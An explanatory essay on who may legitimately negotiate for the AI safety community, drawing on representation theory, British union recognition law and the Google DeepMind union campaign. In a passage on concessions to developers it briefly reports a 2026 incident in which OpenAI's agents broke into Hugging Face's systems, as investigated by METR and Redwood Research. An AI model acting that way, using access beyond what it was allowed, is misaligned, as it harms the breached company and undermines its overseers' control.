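# Who can legitimately represent the AI safety community in negotiations with AI developers and governments

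## What it means to negotiate for a community without a membership

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, evaluators, advocates, funders and company employees who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. It has no formal membership, but small groups within it negotiate with governments and with developers, which are the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). These talks cover who may examine a model before release, what an outside audit covers and what a law requires. If anyone in them claims to speak for the community, others can object that nobody chose that person.

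In a hypothetical case, three researchers at a non-profit agree to endorse a developer's safety plan in return for early access to its models. A month later, the developer's policy staff tell a legislative committee that AI safety researchers support the plan. Hundreds of other people in the field took no part in the talks, and some of them think the plan is weak. When they tell the committee so, they first have to explain why they seem to be contradicting their own side. The three researchers may not have lied or broken any promises. They endorsed the plan in their own names, and the developer presented their endorsement as the whole field's.

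Something like this stretching has happened to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023, under an earlier name, it examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took the work for an audit. METR replied in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. The work was an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement, METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it never had the final version of OpenAI's model. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports that many people in AI safety also believed, wrongly, that METR had standing access to unreleased models. METR had not claimed to represent anyone, but colleagues who thought a competent group was already watching would have had less reason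 to press for access themselves.

### Who belongs to the community

Safety staff at the developers do much of the technical work, studying their employers' models. Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research work from outside, METR and others specialise in evaluation, and advocacy groups campaign for laws or for a halt to development. A few donors fund a large part of this work. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had made more than $205 million in grants since January 2024, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

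People also move between developers, independent groups and governments. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Talks between "the community" and a developer may therefore well have members of the community on both sides.

Nobody can list the AI safety community's members, partly because it has no procedure for joining, even for people who take part for years. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares membership to being a progressive or a conservative, which rests on shared concerns rather than formal enrollment. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how those concerns spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

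Defining the community by its purpose does not settle who belongs to it either. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a test under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that this test fits poorly with how people in the field think and talk. It would include a researcher who studies discrimination by hiring software, whom many would place in a separate "AI ethics" camp concerned with immediate harms. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the safety and ethics camps as often opposed, and work on aligning AI with human values as sometimes a third camp and sometimes part of either. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field, defines the community more narrowly, as researchers who share a commitment to catastrophic and long-term risk, a set of methods and overlapping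 sources of funding.

Whoever chooses among these borders can often determine which side has the majority, because the sentence "most of the AI safety community supports this plan" is neither true nor false until someone says who counts. Counting only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations would leave out university researchers who do the same work under another name. Including or excluding employees of AI developers could reverse the result on any question where their employers have a stake.

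### What a negotiator gives up

Most contact between the AI safety community and developers or governments is advice, lobbying or evaluation rather than negotiation. An adviser supplies information or an opinion, which the recipient can ignore. A lobbyist presses an official to decide one way. An evaluator tests AI systems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically put a series of questions or scenarios to a system and analyse its responses. A negotiator offers to do something, or to refrain from it, if the other side does something in return. The same person may do all four in a week, and the line between lobbying and negotiating is thin. An advocate who argues against a clause in a bill is lobbying, but starts negotiating by offering to drop their opposition to the bill if the clause is removed.

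The AI safety community has a good deal to offer in negotiations, even though it has no army, market share or votes to deliver. The clearest example is endorsement, since a developer's safety plan gains credibility when independent researchers praise it. An advocacy group can also agree to support a weaker bill if a developer stops fighting it.

Silence is a more common and less visible concession. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tells staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. They may point out that a published safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid saying, for example, that no developer has a system close to doing some task. Developers would not open their systems to evaluators who disclose what they learn, but the rule means that the people who know most about a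 model often cannot join a public argument about it. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, described a contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought wide control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

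Cooperation with developers can also lead to concessions. METR and Redwood Research investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI commented on their report, they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two groups stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. According to Reuters, they also said that their judgment in drafting and redacting was influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That was a concession, though its effect is hard to measure, and the investigators may have been right to make it.

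Staff time is scarcer than it looks in a small field. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Developer employees can also bargain with their own labour. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) analysed the wider AI workforce partly as organised workers, who influence management because they are hard to replace as well as because of what they know.

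Most of these things belong to the people who offer them. METR's staff can decide how to spend their time and whether to stay silent, and the three researchers in the invented case can endorse what they like under their own names. But their colleagues' support isn't theirs to give. A question of representation arises when a negotiator offers that support or the other side assumes it is part of the deal.

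### What makes someone a representative

The usual starting point is *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated several meanings of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, which this account follows, explains that what Pitkin called formalistic representation concerns the arrangements around the representative, namely authorization and accountability. Authorization is how someone gets the position. The three researchers would have it if two hundred colleagues had voted beforehand to let them trade an endorsement for access. Accountability is what the constituency (the people represented) can do about the representative's conduct. The researchers would be accountable if the same two hundred could demand an explanation and replace the team if the answer was poor. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge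 points out that "accountability" covers both the explaining and the punishing. A team may publish a candid account of its deal even though its constituents have no way to punish it.

Neither part sets a standard for judging how well the representative does the job, but Pitkin's other views supply three different ones. Descriptive representation depends on resemblance. A delegation of one interpretability researcher, one evaluator, one campaigner and one developer employee would resemble the community better than three evaluators from one office in Berkeley. Symbolic representation depends on whether the represented accept someone as standing for them. Many might accept a famous scientist who warns of AI risks but has never discussed terms with any of them. Substantive representation depends on what the representative does. The three researchers represent their colleagues in this sense if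 the access they win serves those colleagues' needs.

A negotiator can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. The delegation of four might resemble the field closely and still accept a worthless plan. Pitkin thought that the descriptive view leaves no room for accountability, since people answer for what they do and hardly for what they are like. In many disputes over who speaks for AI safety, the two sides are probably applying different tests, with one pointing to results and the other to the absence of a vote.

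Even a negotiator with a clear mandate has to decide how closely to follow it. A delegate carries out the constituency's expressed wishes, while a trustee uses their own judgment for the constituency's good, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would. The two might act differently if colleagues told the team to accept access only with full freedom to publish, and the developer offered access with narrow redactions that the team could challenge in public. A delegate would go back and ask, but a trustee may sign, judging that the offer will expire within the week and that the colleagues would agree if they had seen the draft.

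Pitkin held that representation needs something of both the trustee and the delegate, because the representative must really act and the represented must still in some sense be acting through them. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld has since split the contrast into three questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment they rely on, and how far they respond to sanctions. The answer to one doesn't determine the others. An evaluator could aim at the good of the whole public and trust only its own judgment, like a trustee, yet change course quickly when a donor threatens to leave.

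That last possibility is an instance of the principal-agent problem, which arises when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but usually knows more and may want something different. In the invented case, the three researchers receive all of the access, while the harm from endorsing a weak plan falls mostly on colleagues, whose criticism now carries less weight. The team could therefore sincerely accept a plan that the rest of the field would refuse, and if the terms are confidential, the rest of the field cannot check them.

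Conflicts of interest are usually attributed to money, but dependence on developers for access can also create them. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though developers have given it access and tokens (units of model use). METR relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. These precautions address payment more fully than dependence, since METR cannot evaluate unreleased models if developers refuse access.

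Mansbridge describes two ways for a principal to deal with an agent. Under a sanctions model, the principal assumes that their interests conflict, monitors the agent and punishes bad conduct. Under a selection model, the principal takes care at the start to find an agent who already shares its goals, then relies mainly on explanation and discussion. The selection model seems better suited to a field where many people share a strong motive and few can inspect a confidential deal, but someone still has to select the agent. In the AI safety community, those who come closest to doing this are donors, who choose which groups exist, and developers, who choose which groups get access.

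### Opinions, interests and knowledge

A negotiator might represent what colleagues think, what is good for them, or what they know, and each requires a different kind of permission. Representing their opinions requires the most. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* shares evaluators' fear of human extinction from AI, but argues that the evaluation project is harmful enough that stopping it might be right. An evaluator who wins better access to models cannot claim to have expressed that opinion. The evaluator might still claim to have served the critic's interests, since both want to prevent the same disaster, but that is true only if evaluations help, which the critic disputes. A negotiator who appeals to colleagues' interests can therefore overrule them based on a belief they reject. This will come up often, because *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) found in 17 interviews with experts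 that the field is divided on strategy.

It is also unclear whose interests a negotiator for the AI safety community would represent. People in AI safety mostly say that they work for the sake of everyone, but they also have professional interests, such as grants, jobs and access to models, that could conflict with that goal. A negotiator who answers an objection from colleagues by saying that the deal is good for humanity has switched from representing the community to representing humanity, which did not authorize the deal either.

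A negotiator can represent a community's knowledge more easily than its consent. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts with an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need, and *Activism by the AI Community* applied it to AI researchers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research did not need a vote from other researchers to tell NPR how hard it is to ensure that test results are informative much beyond the settings tested, because the evidence determines whether he is right. An expert can likewise report that present tests cannot show a model to be safe. But accepting a developer's plan on the field's behalf in exchange for better tests is a decision about priorities, and expertise in testing does not by itself give anyone the right to make it without the consent of others in the field.

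### Two senses of legitimacy

Asking whether a negotiator is legitimate can mean asking whether the negotiator has the right to speak for others, which is a moral question, or whether those others accept the negotiator, which a survey could answer. Rehfeld's general theory of representation uses only facts about acceptance and defines a representative as someone whom the relevant audience accepts as one. If the legislative committee treats the three researchers as the voice of the field, then they are its representatives before that audience, whether or not they ought to be. Conversely, a committee elected fairly by the whole field would have a good moral claim to represent it but no influence if developers declined to meet it.

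*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* explains why acceptance by the people represented is an awkward basis for the right to represent them. Representatives help form the preferences of the people they speak for, so those preferences are not an independent measure of how well they have done. A speaker who creates their own constituency also has no earlier authorization or later election to restrain them. If respected evaluators praise a plan, some colleagues will come to approve of it because those evaluators did. Their approval is real, but it is partly a product of the act it is supposed to justify.

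Weighing these considerations differently leads to four views about who may negotiate for the AI safety community. The first is that only people the community has chosen and can remove may negotiate in its name. The second is that speakers may appoint themselves if the people they claim to speak for are able to reject the claim but eventually accept it. The third is that expert knowledge and independence from the other side are enough, without a vote. The fourth is that the community is too divided and its boundaries too unclear for anyone to represent it, so each group may negotiate only for itself.

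## The view that representatives must be chosen and removable

The view that only chosen and removable people may negotiate in the community's name applies a familiar rule to bargaining: people need permission to give away what belongs to someone else. They need that permission before the negotiation. In the invented case, once the developer had told legislators that the field supported its plan, asking the critics would have helped little, because they could only contradict a claim the legislators had already heard.

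Consent at the start isn't enough, because people choose a negotiator before they know what the other side will offer. A team might begin well and, a year later, value its access to the developer's models too much to risk losing it. If colleagues can dismiss the team, it has to consider their reaction before it signs anything. They don't have to prove bad faith. Even if they can't read a confidential agreement, they can decide that the team's explanations no longer make sense and send someone else.

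Elections also give people who disagree a reason to accept the outcome. Critics of evaluations have a reason to stand aside if they lose a vote in which they had the same say as everyone else and can try to win the next one. They have no such reason if an evaluator tells them they are mistaken and they remain unconvinced. None of this depends on voters choosing well, because even a skilled negotiator needs the consent of the people they represent.

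### How union law builds a mandate

Labour law is the most developed model of this view, because unions bargain over the pay of people who may not have wanted a union. In Britain, a union that wants to bargain for a company's workers first asks the company to recognise it. If the company agrees, the recognition is voluntary. If it refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal that can impose recognition. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications received from 30 October 2026, describes the process.

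The union has to propose a bargaining unit, the group of jobs it wants to bargain for, such as all the engineers at one site. If the company objects and they cannot agree, a CAC panel decides. The panel consists of a chair, a member with experience of representing employers and another with experience of representing workers. The panel's choice of unit can determine who wins, because only workers in the unit vote. A union that wins bargains for everyone in the unit, including those who voted no and those who never joined.

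A union applying for recognition needs at least 10% of the unit as members, according to *Trade union law changes from April 2026*, by the law firm Penningtons. Until 6 April 2026, it also had to show that most of the unit would probably favour recognition, and at least 40% of the whole unit had to vote yes, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. A simple majority of the votes cast is now enough. In a unit of 1,000 people where only 300 vote, 151 of them can now choose the representative for all 1,000, whereas the union previously needed at least 400 yes votes.

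The CAC can skip the ballot if more than half of the unit already belongs to the union. It awarded recognition without a ballot in 15 cases and held 11 ballots in 2024–25, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025).

A secret ballot can contradict earlier signs of support. In May 2025 the Communication Workers Union applied to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee accepted the application under the old rules, which required likely majority support. The committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records that all 88 eligible workers voted in the March 2026 ballot, and the union lost by 71 votes to 17. By then the panel had widened the unit to include flexible workers and nine months had passed, so the early support may have been real. Even so, recognising the union on the basis of that support would have given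 these workers a representative that four in five of them voted against.

Workers can also remove a union that represents them. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) records that in April 2026 a group of drivers at the delivery company Evri Premium asked the committee for a secret ballot on the bargaining arrangements of their union, Unite. Members also control who leads the union, because British law requires unions to elect their national executives at least every five years.

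American law does more for workers who voted against a union, partly because it also restricts them more. Under the National Labor Relations Act, a union with majority support becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the unit, so workers who opposed it cannot make a separate deal with the employer. In *Emporium Capwell* (1975), a San Francisco department store fired employees who had bypassed their union and picketed the store over racial discrimination, demanding their own talks. The Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect them.

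In return, the union owes everyone in the unit a duty of fair representation. The Supreme Court established this duty in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), after a union that refused to admit Black firemen had used its position as their representative to bargain away their jobs. In *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), the Court held that a union breaches the duty when its conduct towards someone in the unit is "arbitrary, discriminatory, or in bad faith". The union keeps wide discretion and may, for example, accept a contract that favours experienced workers over new ones if it has an honest reason. An AI safety team under the same duty could accept narrow limits on what evaluators publish, even if some evaluators strongly objected to them, but not limits that applied only to the people who had campaigned against its election.

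The duty partly addresses a weakness in the argument from consent. Someone who votes no and loses has not consented, so a vote cannot obtain the permission of each person whose position is at stake. Requiring unanimity would let a single objector block any deal. An equal vote, combined with fair treatment for the losers, is probably as close to consent as a large group can come.

Union law may nevertheless require a stronger mandate than AI safety negotiators need. A recognised union can change the pay and hours of a worker who opposed it, whereas an AI safety negotiator cannot stop a colleague from publishing a criticism. The colleague loses credibility and time, a smaller harm than losing wages. This suggests that the mandate a negotiator needs should depend on how much others could lose, with a formal vote for the largest concessions and a less formal process for the rest.

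### The Google DeepMind campaign

Staff at Google DeepMind are trying to use the British process in London. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes their bid as an attempt to form the first union at any frontier AI lab. The bid originated in February 2025, when Google removed from its website a commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models in classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

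Employees had already tried petitions and open letters. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one DeepMind software developer said that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that questions at staff meetings had received only "non-answers". The developer said a union would let workers raise their concerns formally in negotiations.

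In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) wrote to Google, asking it to recognise the CWU and Unite as joint representatives of the London staff. The CWU announced that 98% had backed the request in a vote of its members at DeepMind. Google replied that there had been no vote to unionise, a reasonable objection because employees outside the CWU had not voted. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) repeats the percentage without giving a turnout or membership figure. The most specific number is in *Google DeepMind in talks with UK unions amid staff concern*, from the news aggregator AInauten, which refers to "several hundred workers". If 300 members voted, 98% would be 294 people, or 29% of a unit of 1,000. That would be far more than the 10% membership needed for an application, but it would not show that most of the unit wanted a union.

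On 19 May Google declined voluntary recognition and offered to meet the unions through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, with the option to extend, as Muvija M reported for Reuters in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A company spokesperson said that Google DeepMind had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

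While this dispute continued, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, speak to its employees across the UK about the benefits of joining (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). This kind of access lets a union recruit members but doesn't give it the right to bargain for anyone.

The CWU and Unite applied to the CAC for recognition on 12 November 2026. WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's report. Recognition would cover roughly 1,000 Google DeepMind staff in product-focused roles, and the organisers expected a ballot in the coming months. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the number was 1,200 and that the vote would come soon. The figures may differ only because of rounding or because the writers counted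 different jobs. The CAC can still change the bargaining unit if Google disputes it.

Two employees told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half of the 1,200 would vote and that most of those would vote yes. That could mean 301 yes votes from 601 voters, or a quarter of the unit. That would win under the present law, although the old rule would have required 480. If authority depends on consent, a quarter is not much. But the employees who didn't vote would still have had the chance to vote no, and AI safety researchers don't get that chance when someone speaks in their name.

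### What the unions could bargain over

Even a large majority would give the unions a mandate that would not cover the staff's main demands. Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays. The staff want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, restore the commitment it removed, create an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to fall outside collective bargaining. Steinhorn's sources said DeepMind has used a similar legal argument against the union.

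Google could voluntarily agree to discuss more than this, but the CAC cannot order it to. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), recognition also requires employers to inform and, as appropriate, consult the union about collective redundancies and, if the union asks, about health and safety and training. A union can also seek an order for information it needs for bargaining. None of these rights gives employees a say over which customers Google serves.

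The unions might still influence military contracts indirectly. DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini, and many of them would be hard to replace. One researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct and had always come from making controversial projects too costly to continue.

But the voters may not have agreed to pressure of this sort. In a CAC ballot, workers vote on whether they want the union to bargain collectively on their behalf. An engineer could vote yes in the hope of better pay without agreeing to a strike over Gaza, or support such a strike but vote no because they dislike unions. The organisers have been open about their aims, so everyone in the unit would probably know them when voting. Even so, a union that won the ballot and then claimed that DeepMind's staff had voted against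 military contracts would be overstating its mandate, much as the developer in the invented case overstated the three researchers' endorsement.

The mandate would also cover only part of one company's workforce in one country, leaving out DeepMind's American staff, other developers' employees, independent evaluators such as METR, and advocates. Within the unit, a Gemini engineer with no interest in catastrophic risk would have the same vote as a safety researcher. This is right for a union, since both have the same employer, but it means a recognised union at DeepMind could not claim to speak for the AI safety community. The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK will follow their example. If they did, people who do safety work outside the developers would still have no elected representatives.

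### Who would be on the roll

Unions can hold elections because employers keep payrolls. When the CAC receives an application, the company has five working days to provide the name, date of birth and job category of every worker in the proposed unit. The unions can also explain briefly who is eligible. In an earlier campaign across all of Google UK, they invited anyone Google employed in the country to sign, whatever their nationality, and asked staff abroad not to. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* also asked people who belonged to both unions to say so, to avoid counting them twice.

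Nobody could write equally clear instructions for the AI safety community. Suppose 400 researchers and advocates who don't work for AI developers reject a deal by 240 votes to 160, while 300 developer employees support it by 210 to 90. The deal fails if only the first group votes, but passes by 370 to 330 if both groups do.

The community cannot vote on who should have a vote, because it would first need an electorate for that decision. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, after Frederick Whelan's *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983). A popular answer is to include everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. The principle leads to that conclusion more directly in AI safety than in most subjects,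 since many people in the field believe advanced AI endangers all of humanity.

Defenders of elections can reply that workplaces have no natural electorates either. The CWU and Unite first sought support across Google UK, which has about 7,000 employees, and later for a unit of roughly 1,000 at DeepMind. Both boundaries were reasonable, and the unions chose between them for practical reasons. People in AI safety could likewise draw up a separate list of voters for each negotiation, limited to those who would have to work under its terms. If a developer wanted to agree rules on what outside evaluators may publish, someone could probably compile a list of the evaluators at half a dozen organisations in an afternoon, and those evaluators could vote on who should negotiate for them.

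This reply is convincing for narrow agreements, but less so for an endorsement of a bill or of a developer's safety plan, which affects the credibility of the whole field. The field also lacks anything like the CAC to resolve disputes about who belongs on the roll. If donors or developers resolved them instead, they would have a good deal of control over the result.

Another option is to represent only those who join. When about 225 employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in the United States in 2021, they had far fewer members than they needed for formal recognition, as O'Brien (2021) reported in *Google workers form new labor union, a rarity in tech*. They could still elect leaders and speak for those 225 people. An AI safety association could do the same. Its officers would have a mandate from a known number of members, though the association would need further rules for approving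 particular deals. The officers would also have to avoid referring to their association as "the AI safety community".

However, an association that anyone can join is easy to pack. If it has 225 members and membership is free, 226 new members can take it over. A developer could encourage its staff to join in the week before a vote, or a campaign group could encourage the people on its large mailing list to do the same. Unions worry about a similar tactic. In 2023 the GMB union withdrew an application at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry and accused the company of hiring extra workers to dilute its support, which Amazon denied. The current British process makes this tactic less useful, because the employer's list has to show who was in the unit on the day the application arrived.

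An AI safety association could close its membership roll before talks begin, and could also require a fee or a year of work in the field. But someone has to judge what counts as a year of work, and strict rules shift power from whoever recruits fastest to whoever checks the applications. If only employees of established safety organisations qualified, the donors who fund those organisations would indirectly decide who could vote. A fixed closing date and a modest fee seem the safest combination, since neither requires judging anyone's beliefs or employer.

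### Whether elected leaders stay close to their members

The sociologist Robert Michels doubted that elections keep leaders answerable for long. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied socialist parties and trade unions, especially the German Social Democrats, because organisations that believed in equality should have been the least likely to come under the control of a few people. He found that they did anyway. A large organisation needs full-time officials, who come to know its finances and rules better than anyone else and control its newspapers and agenda. Most members have little time for meetings and are often grateful to leave the work to others. The officials then begin to protect their positions and the organisation's survival, even at the expense of its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

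Elected AI safety negotiators would be in much the same position as Michels's officials. A team that signed a confidentiality agreement would know things about a developer's models that members could not learn, and it could answer most criticism by pointing to that knowledge. It would also build relationships with the developer's staff that a new team would have to build from scratch. Members might therefore keep re-electing a team that had become too accommodating, because replacing it seemed risky and they could not find out what it had conceded.

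Michels's law has at least one well-known exception. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, examined the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union in which two permanent parties competed for office and regularly defeated each other. The book attributed this partly to the printers' close social life outside the union, which gave opponents of the leadership places to organise. Officers also earned little more than skilled printers, so they could lose an election and return to their trade without much hardship.

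The AI safety community meets some of these conditions. A negotiator who lost an election could go back to research, and critics have their own organisations and web forums. However, many of those organisations depend on the same few donors, which could make open opposition riskier than it was for the printers. Lipset and his colleagues also regarded the union as a rare case.

The process Michels described can happen just as easily to unelected leaders. The head of a non-profit also accumulates confidential knowledge and useful contacts, and colleagues elsewhere in the field cannot vote that person out. His argument is therefore a reason to expect less from elections, but a reason to do without them only if their drawbacks outweighed their benefits, which is possible in a small field. Someone would have to keep the voter roll, run the ballots and hear complaints, and these people would become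 the full-time officials Michels warned about.

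## The view that self-appointed speakers can earn acceptance

On a less demanding view, anyone may claim to speak for the AI safety community without an election or a list of eligible voters, and seek permission afterwards. The claim carries no authority at first, but it can gain some if the people the speaker claims to represent hear about it, are free to reject it, and accept it.

Some charities and celebrities already act as self-appointed representatives. The political theorist Laura Montanaro gives Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono as examples in her thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*. *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy*, by de Wilde, Vik and colleagues, reports that unelected activists such as Greta Thunberg can make citizens feel politically represented, and that this makes people more satisfied with democracy,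 particularly among marginalised groups. But people who feel represented by a campaigner may still object to a deal the campaigner signs.

### What a representative claim consists of

Most versions of this view draw on the political theorist Michael Saward, who thinks scholars have paid too much attention to elections. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he argues that representation always rests on a claim to represent others, which those others accept or dispute.

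He divides a claim into five parts. A maker puts forward a subject, who stands for an object, which is related to a referent, and offers the claim to an audience. In the invented case of the three researchers, the maker is the developer's policy staff, because they told the legislators that the field supported the plan. The subject is the three researchers. The object is the policy staff's picture of a field in agreement. The referent is the real field, including its critics, and the audience is the committee.

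By this division, the developer made a representative claim about the researchers, who made none themselves. The division also separates the real group from the picture of it. Saward compares the picture to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is not Rembrandt himself. An evaluator who tells a senator that "the field wants mandatory testing" is also presenting a picture of the field, and someone else could present the same people as wanting a halt to development. Saward therefore thinks the contrast between delegates and trustees leaves out an earlier step. Both are supposed to know what their constituents want or need, but someone has to interpret those wants first.

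A claim can fail because people reject the speaker or because they don't recognise themselves in the speaker's description. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard depicted voters as deeply concerned about immigration, and Saward judges that the result did not support this. Saward uses the term "reading back" for challenges in which people ask a speaker, in effect, who they are to say what others want. He accepts that claims can also silence a group, because a speaker who talks in its place can keep it out of the discussion. Yet a speaker who makes a claim also tells an audience that the group exists and matters. Once the developer had cited "AI safety researchers", the critics could write to the committee as AI safety researchers and expect to be read.

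The 2006 article mainly explains how claims work and leaves open which of them deserve respect. Saward addressed that question in a 2010 book. He summarises its core argument in the conference paper *Making Representations*, which holds that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Only acceptance by their colleagues could give the three researchers a right to speak for the field. They would gain influence if the committee believed the developer, but the appropriate constituency cannot just be whoever hears the claim. The conditions presumably include that the constituency's members know about the claim and can refuse it without punishment.

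A commentary on the book, also called *Making representations*, asks what role the real group can still play if speakers help to create the group they describe. Saward's article had granted that people exist before anyone describes them, so a description can be wrong about them. That answer works better for descriptions that records can settle, such as whether a thousand people work for AI companies, than for those they can't, such as whether "the field" has lost patience with voluntary safety plans.

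### Montanaro's conditions

In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018), Montanaro asks how to identify a legitimate representative when several people make conflicting claims and no election can decide between them. She argues that self-appointed representatives can be democratic, though they often aren't.

Her test depends on two groups: the affected constituency, whose interests are at stake, and the authorizing constituency, which can give the speaker support or take it away. A self-appointed representative is legitimate to the extent that the affected people can authorize the speaker and hold the speaker to account. An anti-poverty charity fails this test if its donors can punish it but the poor cannot, however much good it does.

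Many AI safety organisations would struggle to pass this test. Suppose an evaluation group negotiates rules on what all outside evaluators may publish. Its donor can end its funding and the developer can end its access, but evaluators elsewhere can only complain. The group would be answerable to the wrong people. It could strengthen its claim to speak for the other evaluators by giving them some real control. For example, it could form a coalition that any of them can publicly leave, and promise to withdraw from the talks if half of them do. This would take far fewer resources than an election.

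Montanaro notes that many people trust representatives who come from the community, because closeness may make communication and accountability easier. People in AI safety often share offices, employers and friends, but a negotiator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can explain very little, even to close colleagues and friends.

### People who become spokespersons without asking

Saward and Montanaro mostly discuss people who put themselves forward. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that a person can become a representative without wanting to or even knowing it. This happens through "audience uptake", when an audience sincerely takes one person to speak or act for others. The audience may ascribe the speaker's words to the group, treat the speaker as a reliable source about the group, or invite the speaker to stand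 in for it. The audience can be badly mistaken, as when students ask a Jamaican classmate what it is like to grow up Black in America, but her answer will still affect what they believe about Black Americans.

Much of Salkin's article concerns the Montgomery bus boycott. On 8 December 1955, Martin Luther King and other members of the Montgomery Improvement Association met city officials. The mayor asked who their spokesman was, everyone looked at King, and he became the spokesman. On 21 January the mayor met three little-known Black ministers from outside the association and announced a settlement that kept ten front seats for white passengers. Salkin thinks the mayor did not sincerely regard the three as representatives, since he already knew that King was the main one, but treated them as representatives so that others would believe they were.

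The developer in the invented case did much the same. Its policy staff may have known that three people could not speak for hundreds, but uptake occurred as soon as the committee believed them. The misunderstanding about METR's early work was a more innocent case of uptake, since METR had made no such claim.

According to Salkin, people who have the power to influence an audience owe duties to those they represent, even if they never sought that power, although their willingness affects how strong the duties are. The three researchers would therefore have some duty to correct the record once they learned what the committee had heard. A correction may not be enough, because, as Townsend and Lupin (2021) point out in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, listeners can still treat people as speaking for a group after they disavow any authority to do so, especially if the speakers belong to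 a subordinated group.

Salkin also assigns duties to audiences. Before treating someone as a spokesperson, an audience should ask whether that person knows enough about the group and is willing to speak for it, and whether the group's members accept them. She adds that audiences should be cautious about relying on other audiences' choices, because doing so may repeat an error or entrench the existing spokespersons. A committee that invites the same evaluator as the last committee did takes this risk.

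### The harm of speaking for others

In Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin traces her interest in the subject partly to an essay by the philosopher Linda Alcoff, *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991). Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. She opens with the case of Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about the lives of Native Canadian women in the first person. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed.

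The complaint did not depend on whether what Cameron wrote was true. Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects how listeners understand and value the words, and that privileged people who speak for others often make it harder for those others to be heard. She rejects the idea that people should speak only for themselves, because that would abandon some groups that nobody else will listen to, and because one person's words affect others in any case. Instead, she asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position shapes what they say, whether they can answer for it and what effects it is likely to have.

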